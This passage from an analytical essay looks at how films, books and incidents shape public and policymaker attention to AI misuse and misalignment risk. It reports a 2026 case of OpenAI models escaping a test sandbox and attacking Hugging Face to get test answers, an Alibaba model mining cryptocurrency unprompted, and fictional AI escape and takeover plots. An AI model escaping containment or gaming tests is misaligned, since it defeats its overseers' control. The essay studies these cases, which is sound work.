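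More than half of American adults watched The Day After, so its audience was less self-selected than most. A bigger problem than self-selection is that weeks of news coverage also reached people who didn't watch, and they too thought about nuclear war more, so comparing viewers with non-viewers misses much of the effect. Schofield and Pavelchak compared the same people's answers before and after the broadcast, but other news from those weeks might explain some of the change. After the broadcast, their respondents felt less able to help prevent a war but were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities.

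The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before it aired. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. But Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and arms talks did not resume for more than a year.

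The film could have influenced Reagan slowly, but he had other reasons to fear a war that autumn. In September, the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and in November, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Reagan also took the film as a reason to order faster research on missile defence, which was not what the freeze campaigners had hoped for.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

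In the Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and abruptly brings on a new ice age. Leiserowitz's account, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, describes national surveys in the United States before and after the film's release. Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned filmgoers at a British cinema for *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), and Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz did the same in Germany for *Double Impact* (2004).

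| | United States | Norwich, England | Six German cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Filmgoers with everyone else | 301 filmgoers, before and after | 1,118 filmgoers, before and after |
| Concern about climate change | 83% of filmgoers, 72% of others | Rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Not measured |
| Judged likelihood | Filmgoers were more likely to expect extreme weather and to think a new ice age possible | Expectation of experiencing climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 | Climate change seemed less probable |
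| Willingness to act | Higher among filmgoers | 44% said they would try to do more | Stronger, including demands for political action |

The American gap is hard to interpret because people chose whether to see the film. If the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised national concern from 72% to about 73%, because about 10% of Americans saw it. But worried people may have been keener to go, in which case the film could have caused none of the gap and national concern was about 73% all along. An ordinary poll can't distinguish a one-point rise from no change. Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences, but filmgoers may still have been more worried beforehand than other people of the same age and party.

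The Norwich survey has less of this problem, since it questioned the same people twice and only 5% had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films. Most people gave the same answer both times, while about 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned.

In both European studies, the film made climate change seem less likely. Reusswig and colleagues note that its sudden freeze clashed with the familiar picture of slow warming. Some members of the Norwich focus groups couldn't tell the science from the fiction, and one rejected the whole story because he didn't believe the world could freeze in a day. A film about an AI takeover could likewise leave people more worried but also readier to dismiss the danger as fantasy.

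The film did not make viewers in Norwich less worried about other risks. Their concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species rose along with their concern about the climate, while their concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not change significantly. If the film had just put viewers in a bad mood, their concern about all of these should have risen, so they probably thought of environmental dangers as connected.

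Self-selection is a much worse problem for campaigning films. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, surveyed 241 people in Edinburgh who went to see *The Age of Stupid*, about a world ruined by climate change. Before the film, 82% were already very concerned about the climate. Afterwards, viewers felt more motivated and more able to act, but both effects were gone 10 to 14 weeks later.

News coverage can carry a film's subject to people who never see it. According to a column on Big Think, *The Day After Tomorrow* drew more press attention to global warming than either Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* or a report by the United Nations' climate panel. But the film's audience did not necessarily make the issue a high priority. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports that Americans were widely concerned about global warming but worried about it less and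 gave it low priority. Americans now view AI in much the same way.

### *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*AI 2027*, one of the two best-known recent warnings about misalignment, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In the story, OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research, and its staff then find signs that one of the systems is working against them. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and its AI eventually kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

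Kokotajlo and his co-authors argued that writing out a complete story makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. They compared this to armed forces rehearsing a war over Taiwan without knowing whether or how it will happen.

Critics objected that the detail made the forecast look more scientific than it was. Ali Farhadi, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that it did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. The blogger titotal examined the model behind the dates and found that one of its curves predicted superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of the starting point. The team accepted some criticisms and revised the model. Under the conjunction rule, the whole story also cannot be more probable than any single event in it.

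Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, relies mainly on direct argument. They contend that developers grow AI systems without being able to choose the systems' goals, and that a system much smarter than people would defeat them. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the route to it, just as someone playing chess against a strong computer program can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing.

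Yudkowsky and Soares still included a story, in the middle of their book, about an AI called Sable that escapes from its company and releases an engineered disease. They present it as one illustration, not a forecast. Like *AI 2027*, the book takes its most frightening image from warnings about misuse, perhaps because readers can picture an epidemic more easily than a conflict with a superior mind.

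Reviewers mostly criticized the book's argument. The philosopher William MacAskill thought it relied too heavily on an analogy with human evolution and neglected what developers could learn from weaker systems first. Adam Becker, a science writer, complained in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made an evidence-based case. These objections concern the argument's merits and don't show whether it persuaded readers. No published study seems to have questioned readers of either work before and after reading it.

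### The Harvard audience

The closest substitute is the survey at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026, where the average estimate of the risk rose by about six points. The talk was less one-sided than a book because Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered Kestin's questions for 35 and the audience's for another 13.

The audience already gave the issue high priority. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Respondents did not have to rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, so they could agree more strongly without giving either less weight.

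The talk also created a gap between newcomers' and experts' estimates of the risk. Beforehand, estimates did not depend significantly on how much people knew about the subject. After the talk, the average rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little about it, 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those with a great deal, but fell by 4 among self-described experts.

The newcomers overshot if the experts are the right standard, but only 2 of the 10 experts changed their answers, and nobody checked their expertise. Newcomers also had the most to learn, so we would expect them to change their answers the most even if the talk was accurate. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. People who would never attend such a talk might react quite differently.

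### Science fiction

Almost everyone had seen a film in which a machine turns on its makers long before these books appeared. Many scholars think such stories mislead people. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in 2020. The interviewees complained that popular accounts present AI as either a miracle cure or a mortal threat. They blamed the media, technology companies and science fiction, and wanted more stories about everyday uses, such as medical scans. Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories distract the public from what the technology can do.

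These interviews show only what scholars believe about the public, but there is some more direct evidence. In a British survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal (2019), 25% of respondents thought AI meant robots. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But the films may not have caused this opposition, and opposing such weapons is not necessarily a mistake.

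Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2007 that people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* treat an invented story as if it were a past case. The film's hostile machines also misrepresent misalignment.

Fiction has made it easy to explain that a machine might disobey. HAL 9000 is a fairly good illustration of misalignment, since it kills the crew to protect its mission. Audiences also don't believe everything they watch. One man in Norwich said that after the horror film *28 Days Later* he spent about a month wondering how he would protect his family from zombies, and that *The Day After Tomorrow* affected him in the same way. He thought about the danger without believing it was real. The German respondents who rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than AI acting as a judge don't seem to have taken their fears directly from films either.

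Fiction can also make a real danger easier to dismiss. A politician who hears about an AI escaping its developers may think of a film and stop listening. That reaction became harder to defend in July 2026, when the programmer Simon Willison called a news story "science fiction that happened".

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models broke out of the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that they were trying to get the answers to the test. The immediate damage was limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long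 worried about, and that many called it a warning shot.

The OpenAI incident was much smaller than the catastrophes in *AI 2027* or Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and OpenAI was apparently still able to shut its models down. A sceptic might see it as a badly contained test, because OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards and told them to look for security flaws. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports a different view from Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade. He said the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out and did it anyway. On his reading, the incident fits misalignment better than most films do, because the models were pursuing a high score and had no hostility towards Hugging Face.

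An unexpected event like this can serve as a natural experiment, ideally when a pollster is already interviewing people as the news breaks, so that researchers can compare those who answered just before with those who answered just after. There doesn't seem to be such a poll for the Hugging Face incident. The closest evidence is Quinnipiac University's question about harm in daily life, which got similar answers in March and September.

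That is weak evidence that the incident had no effect. An escaped AI could alarm people who don't expect it to affect their own day. Concern could also have risen in July and fallen back by September, as the salience of nuclear war did after *The Day After*.

A real shift might also have been too small for polls to detect. Suppose a quarter of Americans heard about the incident and a tenth of those changed their answer. The national figure would move by 2.5 points, but two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by 4 points by chance.

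Support on other questions was too high to rise much further. In September, 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can say how much of this support resulted from the incident.

Even a large change would have had several possible causes. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had found that one of their models was trying to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. In April, an Anthropic model under test emailed the company's head of model safety to say it was on the internet. The warnings from Amodei and other industry leaders followed in September, just before Quinnipiac's second poll. A similar coincidence occurred in 1979, when *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear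 plant, opened less than two weeks before the real accident at Three Mile Island. Nobody can fully separate the film's effect from the accident's.

There are now real examples of misalignment, which there weren't when most of the research on AI warnings began, but they may be less memorable than examples of misuse. The theft of a set of test answers has no victim people can picture, unlike the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The theft also looks like an ordinary cyberattack, so some people may remember it as just another hack.

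Two months after the incident, Quinnipiac still found more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents. The gap may have been wider before July. Engagious's focus groups suggest that hearing about the incident can make loss of control more believable, but many people may never hear about it.

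## Evidence on policymakers

A warning about AI can affect policy without changing public opinion if it reaches the right officials. Researchers have run few experiments on officials. In the most relevant one, American legislators were about as likely to seek more information on AI after receiving a story as after receiving expert facts. Most other evidence comes from case histories, surveys and counts of policy documents. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in those documents about three times as often as AI systems with goals of their own, but vivid warnings may not be the reason.

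### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists now at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. Every email included an invitation to a webinar on AI, and the researchers randomly varied the rest. Some legislators got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also emphasized either AI's ethical implications or its role in economic and technological competition.

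*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) found that, compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The researchers conclude only that stories did as well as expert information. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition.

Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. It did not include votes, and a policymaker's assistant may have clicked the link. The percentages are relative to the control group, so if 30 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean about 40 in every 1,000.

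The experiment did not test warnings about catastrophic risk. Williams's arrest was real, so his story gave legislators evidence as well as a person to picture. A story about an AI takeover would give them only an imagined case, and they might be less willing to follow it up.

Whether the sender tells their own story may also matter. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials in which Penn State researchers sent American lawmakers fact sheets on substance use. Lawmakers clicked more often when the sender described their own experience or reasons for studying the subject. Telling someone else's story did not increase engagement and sometimes reduced it. This is hard to reconcile with the AI experiment, where Williams's story worked although he wasn't the sender. The Penn State team wrote only to lawmakers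 already known for their work on substance use, who may have been interested without a story.

If the Penn State result applies to AI, it may favor risks that people can describe from experience. A bereaved parent can write to a legislator about a chatbot, and an engineer can describe a system that got around its restrictions, but nobody can write as the survivor of an AI takeover.

### Whether Congress follows the public

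Officials may also take up an issue because the public is talking about it. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, Congress tweeted about AI 22% more than usual, or about 1.5 tweets above the average of 6.7. The link in the other direction was only about 2%. In a second model, which looked at whether one group's tweets came before the other's, the public also appeared to lead.

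The link was clear when the public discussed AI's economic promise. The estimate for ethical concerns was 13%, which could be due to chance, but this evidence is too weak to show that Congress ignores the public on ethics. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, but stayed below a tenth of the public's. Something other than the public's tweets must have driven most of that growth.

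Schiff cautions against treating the results as causal, partly because the models leave out news events that could have prompted both groups to tweet. People who used the hashtag #AI in 2018 were also not typical voters. Still, *Bottom up top down*, a study of 122 million tweets on many issues, found that state legislators responded both to debates in Congress and to the public in their own states. A warning that gets the public talking may therefore reach legislators indirectly, though neither study shows that such a warning changes what legislators do.

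### How one case reaches the agenda

Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments act when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood is favourable. A disaster can open a brief "window" in which advocates present a proposal they already have as a solution to the newly prominent problem. Kingdon thought such events rarely put an issue on the agenda by themselves, and more often reinforced a concern that officials already had.

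Thomas Birkland gave a stricter definition in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest possible greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. One example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for well over a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. The spill seems to have determined when Congress acted, though much of the law came from years of earlier work.

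By this account, the effect of an AI incident depends on which proposals are ready when it happens. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, officials could quickly take up existing plans for checking DNA orders. A loss-of-control incident might produce less legislation because fewer people had worked out what the law should say.

In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the *availability cascade*, in which people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it easier to call to mind and so more plausible, and still more people repeat it. Some join in because they take other people's belief as evidence. Others join in despite private doubts because they don't want to look callous or ignorant. Kuran and Sunstein called campaigners who set off such cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs".

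Suppose one legislator reads a report about chatbots and tells a colleague that chatbots are dangerous. The colleague tells two more, and soon ten legislators believe it. Only the first has read anything, so if the report is wrong, all ten are wrong. An eleventh legislator mistakenly thinks that ten people have judged the matter independently.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. They argued that fear of the site far exceeded the evidence of harm and helped produce the Superfund law of 1980, which funds the cleanup of toxic waste. But a cascade can also spread a true belief, so finding one doesn't show that the resulting law was a mistake.

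### Presidents and thrillers

People who believe vivid stories are powerful often cite three cases besides *The Day After* in which fiction is said to have influenced a president.

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, which then nearly starts a nuclear war because it can't tell a game from reality. Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016) recounts that Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

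This is the best documented of the three cases, because Kaplan traces the steps from Reagan's question to an answer, a review and then the directive. That is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan to ask. The directive might still have come without the film, since hackers broke into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory that same summer. The engineer Willis Ware, who advised the film's writers, had written about the weakness of such computers in 1967, so the film's main effect may have been to bring an expert's argument to Reagan, who had never heard it.

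The journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad report in *Germs* (2001) that Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) alarmed Bill Clinton, and that he asked officials how plausible its plot was. In the novel, a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. In May 1998, Clinton issued new directives on terrorism and announced plans to stockpile medicines against biological attack.

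However, Clinton had signed a directive on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction in June 1995, three months after a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and Congress had funded training for emergency workers in 1996. The novel can't have started a policy already under way, though it may have made Clinton more determined or changed some details.

The evidence is weakest for Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden was already concerned, and that he had seen fake images of himself and heard how AI can clone a voice. The film opened in the United States on 12 July 2023, and by 21 July the White House had announced that it was developing an executive order. Reed's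 account, given on the day Biden signed the order, is evidence that Biden watched the film but doesn't establish whether it influenced him.

All three cases also suffer from selection bias. Reagan watched more than 300 films as president, and people don't recount the ones that had no effect.

Even if the films did matter, they didn't determine which danger the policies addressed. *WarGames* and *Mission: Impossible* both show a machine that people can't control. Reagan's directive was mainly about protecting computers from spies and intruders. Biden's order defined the models of most concern by three kinds of dangerous ability, and only one of them was evading human control. The other two were helping with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks. Officials who were moved by the films may still have focused on threats from people because they already had agencies and laws for dealing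 with them.

### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine offer a more recent test, with dates for both the public reaction and the laws.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Setzer, aged 14, dies |
| October 2024 | His mother sues the chatbot company Character.AI |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots |
| April 2025 | Raine, aged 16, dies |
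| May 2025 | New York enacts safeguards for companion chatbots |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Parents from both families testify to the US Senate, and a federal regulator demands information from seven companies |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 and vetoes a stricter bill |

Trippenbach and colleagues report that American searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was running many stories about AI and suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" had remained very low even after hundreds of experts signed a public warning about it in 2023. The timing suggests that the deaths made people interested in regulation in a way that warnings of extinction had not, although a rise in searches doesn't show what people wanted regulation to do.

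The surge in searches can't have started the legislation, because New York had already passed its law by then and California's bill, SB 243, was seven months old. Setzer's death came before both, and his mother campaigned for SB 243, so the case may well have influenced legislators before most of the public took notice. The surge may still have made SB 243 harder to vote against or veto.

The laws target the kinds of harm seen in the cases. New York and California require companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they aren't human. California also requires chatbots to remind children to take breaks, and lets people sue. None of these measures would reveal whether a model could help make a virus or would resist being shut down. So far, the deaths have led to narrow rules, as critics of starting with everyday harms expected.

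The narrow law did not stop California from passing a broader one. Two weeks before he signed SB 243, the governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a system commits without meaningful human oversight, and systems that evade their developers' control. SB 53 grew out of the fight over SB 1047 and a report by an expert group, and no individual victim was central to the case for it. One state in one year is too little evidence to rule out that narrow laws crowd out broader ones.

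It is also unclear whether chatbots received disproportionate attention. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how many people chatbots harmed or helped, but it suggests that legislators were responding to a problem wider than two memorable deaths.

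### Which risks AI policies cover

Case histories show how a risk can get onto the agenda, but not how governments divide their attention overall. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines that division using 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, executive orders and bills that never passed. A language model had rated how fully each document covered each of 24 risks. The table shows ten of those risks.

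| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| AI that is incapable or unreliable | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
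| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 21 (3%) | 1 |

Catastrophic misuse is mentioned about three times as often as misalignment and discussed in detail nearly five times as often. The true gap may be smaller or larger, because the term "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that either a criminal or a misaligned system could use.

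Governments write more about security flaws and unreliable software than about engineered viruses and killer robots, which suggests that vividness doesn't decide what they cover. Public worry doesn't explain the order either, since jobs are among Americans' chief concerns about AI but appear in only one document in 20. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more coverage when they fit categories that regulators already use, such as privacy and computer security. This could explain why misuse gets more coverage than misalignment, even if vivid scenarios had no influence on officials, because weapons and cyberattacks fit such categories and a system with unintended goals does not.

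The counts are a rough measure of attention. They give a failed bill the same weight as a major executive order, and they leave out classified documents and general laws that also apply to AI. The language model could also make mistakes when rating documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, from the project that produced the ratings, reports that the model misapplied one of the most frequently covered risk categories, "governance failure", so the table omits it. The documents end six months before the Hugging Face incident, so they can't show whether officials now write more about loss of control.

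State governments have paid even less attention to misalignment. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, and only about one in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, while 61% mentioned discrimination and 44% mentioned false information. The committees generally wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, and they listed no risks in agriculture. State bills have a similar emphasis. Most aim to protect individuals, safeguard information or set up general systems of governance, according to *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026).

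These reports give little support to the complaint that talk of extinction has taken over policymaking. At state level, attention to both kinds of catastrophe has displaced hardly any other issues.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also set up a team to study criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

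The institute's new name is a poor guide to how it divides its effort between two catastrophic risks, misuse and misalignment. Its budgets and staffing would be better evidence. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. The government expressly ruled out work on bias, an immediate harm, but not work on misalignment.

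The United States made a similar change that June, when its own AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department said the centre would focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus favours work on misuse, because testers can check whether a model gives useful advice on a weapon more easily than whether it would one day act against its operators. It can also lead officials to neglect a danger because it is hard to measure, though they may see themselves as following the evidence.

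Party politics can also affect these choices. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied early state laws on AI and found that the parties cooperated partly because no one had yet claimed the issue as their own. Advocates could attach AI to whichever policy area was least divisive. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects the parties already disagreed on. A campaigner might therefore present a danger as a matter of national security or child protection because both parties will listen, regardless of how it ranks among AI risks.

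### What officials believe

Surveys of officials show more worry about everyday harms than about any one catastrophe, although the surveys haven't measured both in the same way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the two years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation by 2050. Asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, 24% said they didn't know.

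Officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out in between, so the officials may have been reacting to a product they could try themselves, or to the many warnings about AI that appeared in the same months. Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms but disagreed about policies.

Many officials say they know little about AI. In the American survey, 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about it. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% of British members of parliament felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. These surveys are more than three years old, and recent ones are hard to find because legislators seldom answer surveys. When Jacobson and her co-authors emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, they got 129 responses.

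### What campaigners report from briefings

Officials who know little about AI may be open to a direct explanation of extinction risk, even without a dramatic story or an identifiable victim. The main evidence is ControlAI's campaign for signatures in the British parliament, which began in September 2024 (ControlAI, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*).

Winning support became easier as the list of supporters grew. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that existing supporters introduced the group to colleagues, and that politicians found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. More constituents also wrote to their representatives using ControlAI's email tool. This resembles Kuran and Sunstein's account of a cascade, with each signature making the next one safer. Later signatures are therefore weaker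 evidence of independent judgement than earlier ones.

The campaign has put loss of control on parliament's agenda. ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada. In March 2026, 11 MPs from several parties backed an amendment that would make ministers report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes the amendment as the first proposed British law to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills individual members bring without the government's backing very rarely become law.

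These results count against the idea that politicians will take up only dangers they can easily picture. But they come mostly from the campaigners themselves, and politicians who agree to a briefing may be unusually receptive. ControlAI could test its influence by drawing up a list of politicians, briefing a random half first, and comparing what the two halves say in parliament over the next few months.

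## Comparing public attention with expert estimates

Judging whether vivid warnings distort priorities requires some estimate of how the risks compare, and specialists are the obvious source. In the most detailed recent survey, specialists thought a catastrophe from misuse slightly more likely than one from misalignment. The public also leans towards worrying about misuse, but the two results measure such different things that comparing them can't show whether the public has the balance right. The balance also matters less if the same measures protect against both dangers, as some do.

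### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, they see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. The researchers held three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

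The experts assessed 24 risks. For each risk in their own area, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 20 points on the top level was giving that risk a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

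A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts who thought a risk could cause several types of harm had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with precautions |
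|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The 17% for AI pursuing its own goals, the study's category for misalignment, is inferred. Saeri and colleagues report that precautions lowered the estimate by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the original figure must have been between about 16% and 18%, allowing for rounding.

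The estimate for misuse is therefore about 4 points higher than the one for misalignment, but the interval for weapons and cyberattacks easily includes 17%. The groups who rated the two risks also only partly overlapped. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment. People may choose to specialise in a risk because it already worries them.

The category with the highest figure, dangerous capabilities (21.5%), covers harm from AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. The weapons category covers only cases where people use AI as a tool. An AI system that helps a terrorist make a virus could belong in either category. If most of the 21.5% came from systems acting on their own, misalignment might be the larger danger overall, but if most of it came from criminals,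 misuse would be further ahead. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that the categories overlap and their probabilities aren't independent, so adding the figures together wouldn't show which danger is larger.

### Why the poll and the estimates don't convert

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The experts' estimates of 21% and 17% have a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. The public's ratio is over a quarter higher, but this does not show that the public gives misuse that much more attention than it deserves.

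That calculation would be meaningless because the poll counts people, while the experts' figures are average probabilities. If every American agreed with the experts' figures and worried in proportion to them, they would all choose misuse, and Quinnipiac would have found a split of 100% to 0%.

The two groups also judged different dangers. Quinnipiac set no deadline and no minimum amount of harm. Its misuse option covered anything people might do with AI to harm humanity, while the Delphi experts rated fraud and disinformation separately from weapons and cyberattacks.

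The experts' threshold for a catastrophe is also far below extinction. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost an estimated $10 billion. An attack ten times as costly would roughly reach the threshold even if it killed no one, and it would count the same as the end of humanity. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

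A narrower forecast suggests that much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may reflect risks other than epidemics. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. At 1.5% a year, the chance over five years is about 7%, a third of the Delphi figure, even though the institute's threshold was only a tenth as many deaths. The Delphi experts may have been thinking largely of cyberattacks and other weapons, or may just have been more pessimistic.

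### How severity and time change the order

The Delphi experts judged the chance of fairly large harms by 2030. The order of the risks can reverse for worse harms or a longer period.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe in 5 years | 4% | 3% | Misuse |
| Chance of a catastrophe in 25 years | 18% | 31% | Misalignment |
| Average deaths if it happens | 2 million | 20 million | Misalignment |
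| Expected deaths in 5 years | 80,000 | 600,000 | Misalignment |
| Share of the harm that action could prevent | 60% | 5% | Misuse |
| Expected deaths that action could avert in 5 years | 48,000 | 30,000 | Misuse |

In this example, the chance of catastrophic misuse is 4% in every five-year period. The chance of catastrophic misalignment starts at 3% but rises by two points each period as systems become more capable. People can do the arithmetic correctly and still rank the two risks differently, depending on what they measure. Misuse ranks first by likelihood over the next five years and by the number of deaths that action could avert, while misalignment ranks first by the number of deaths.

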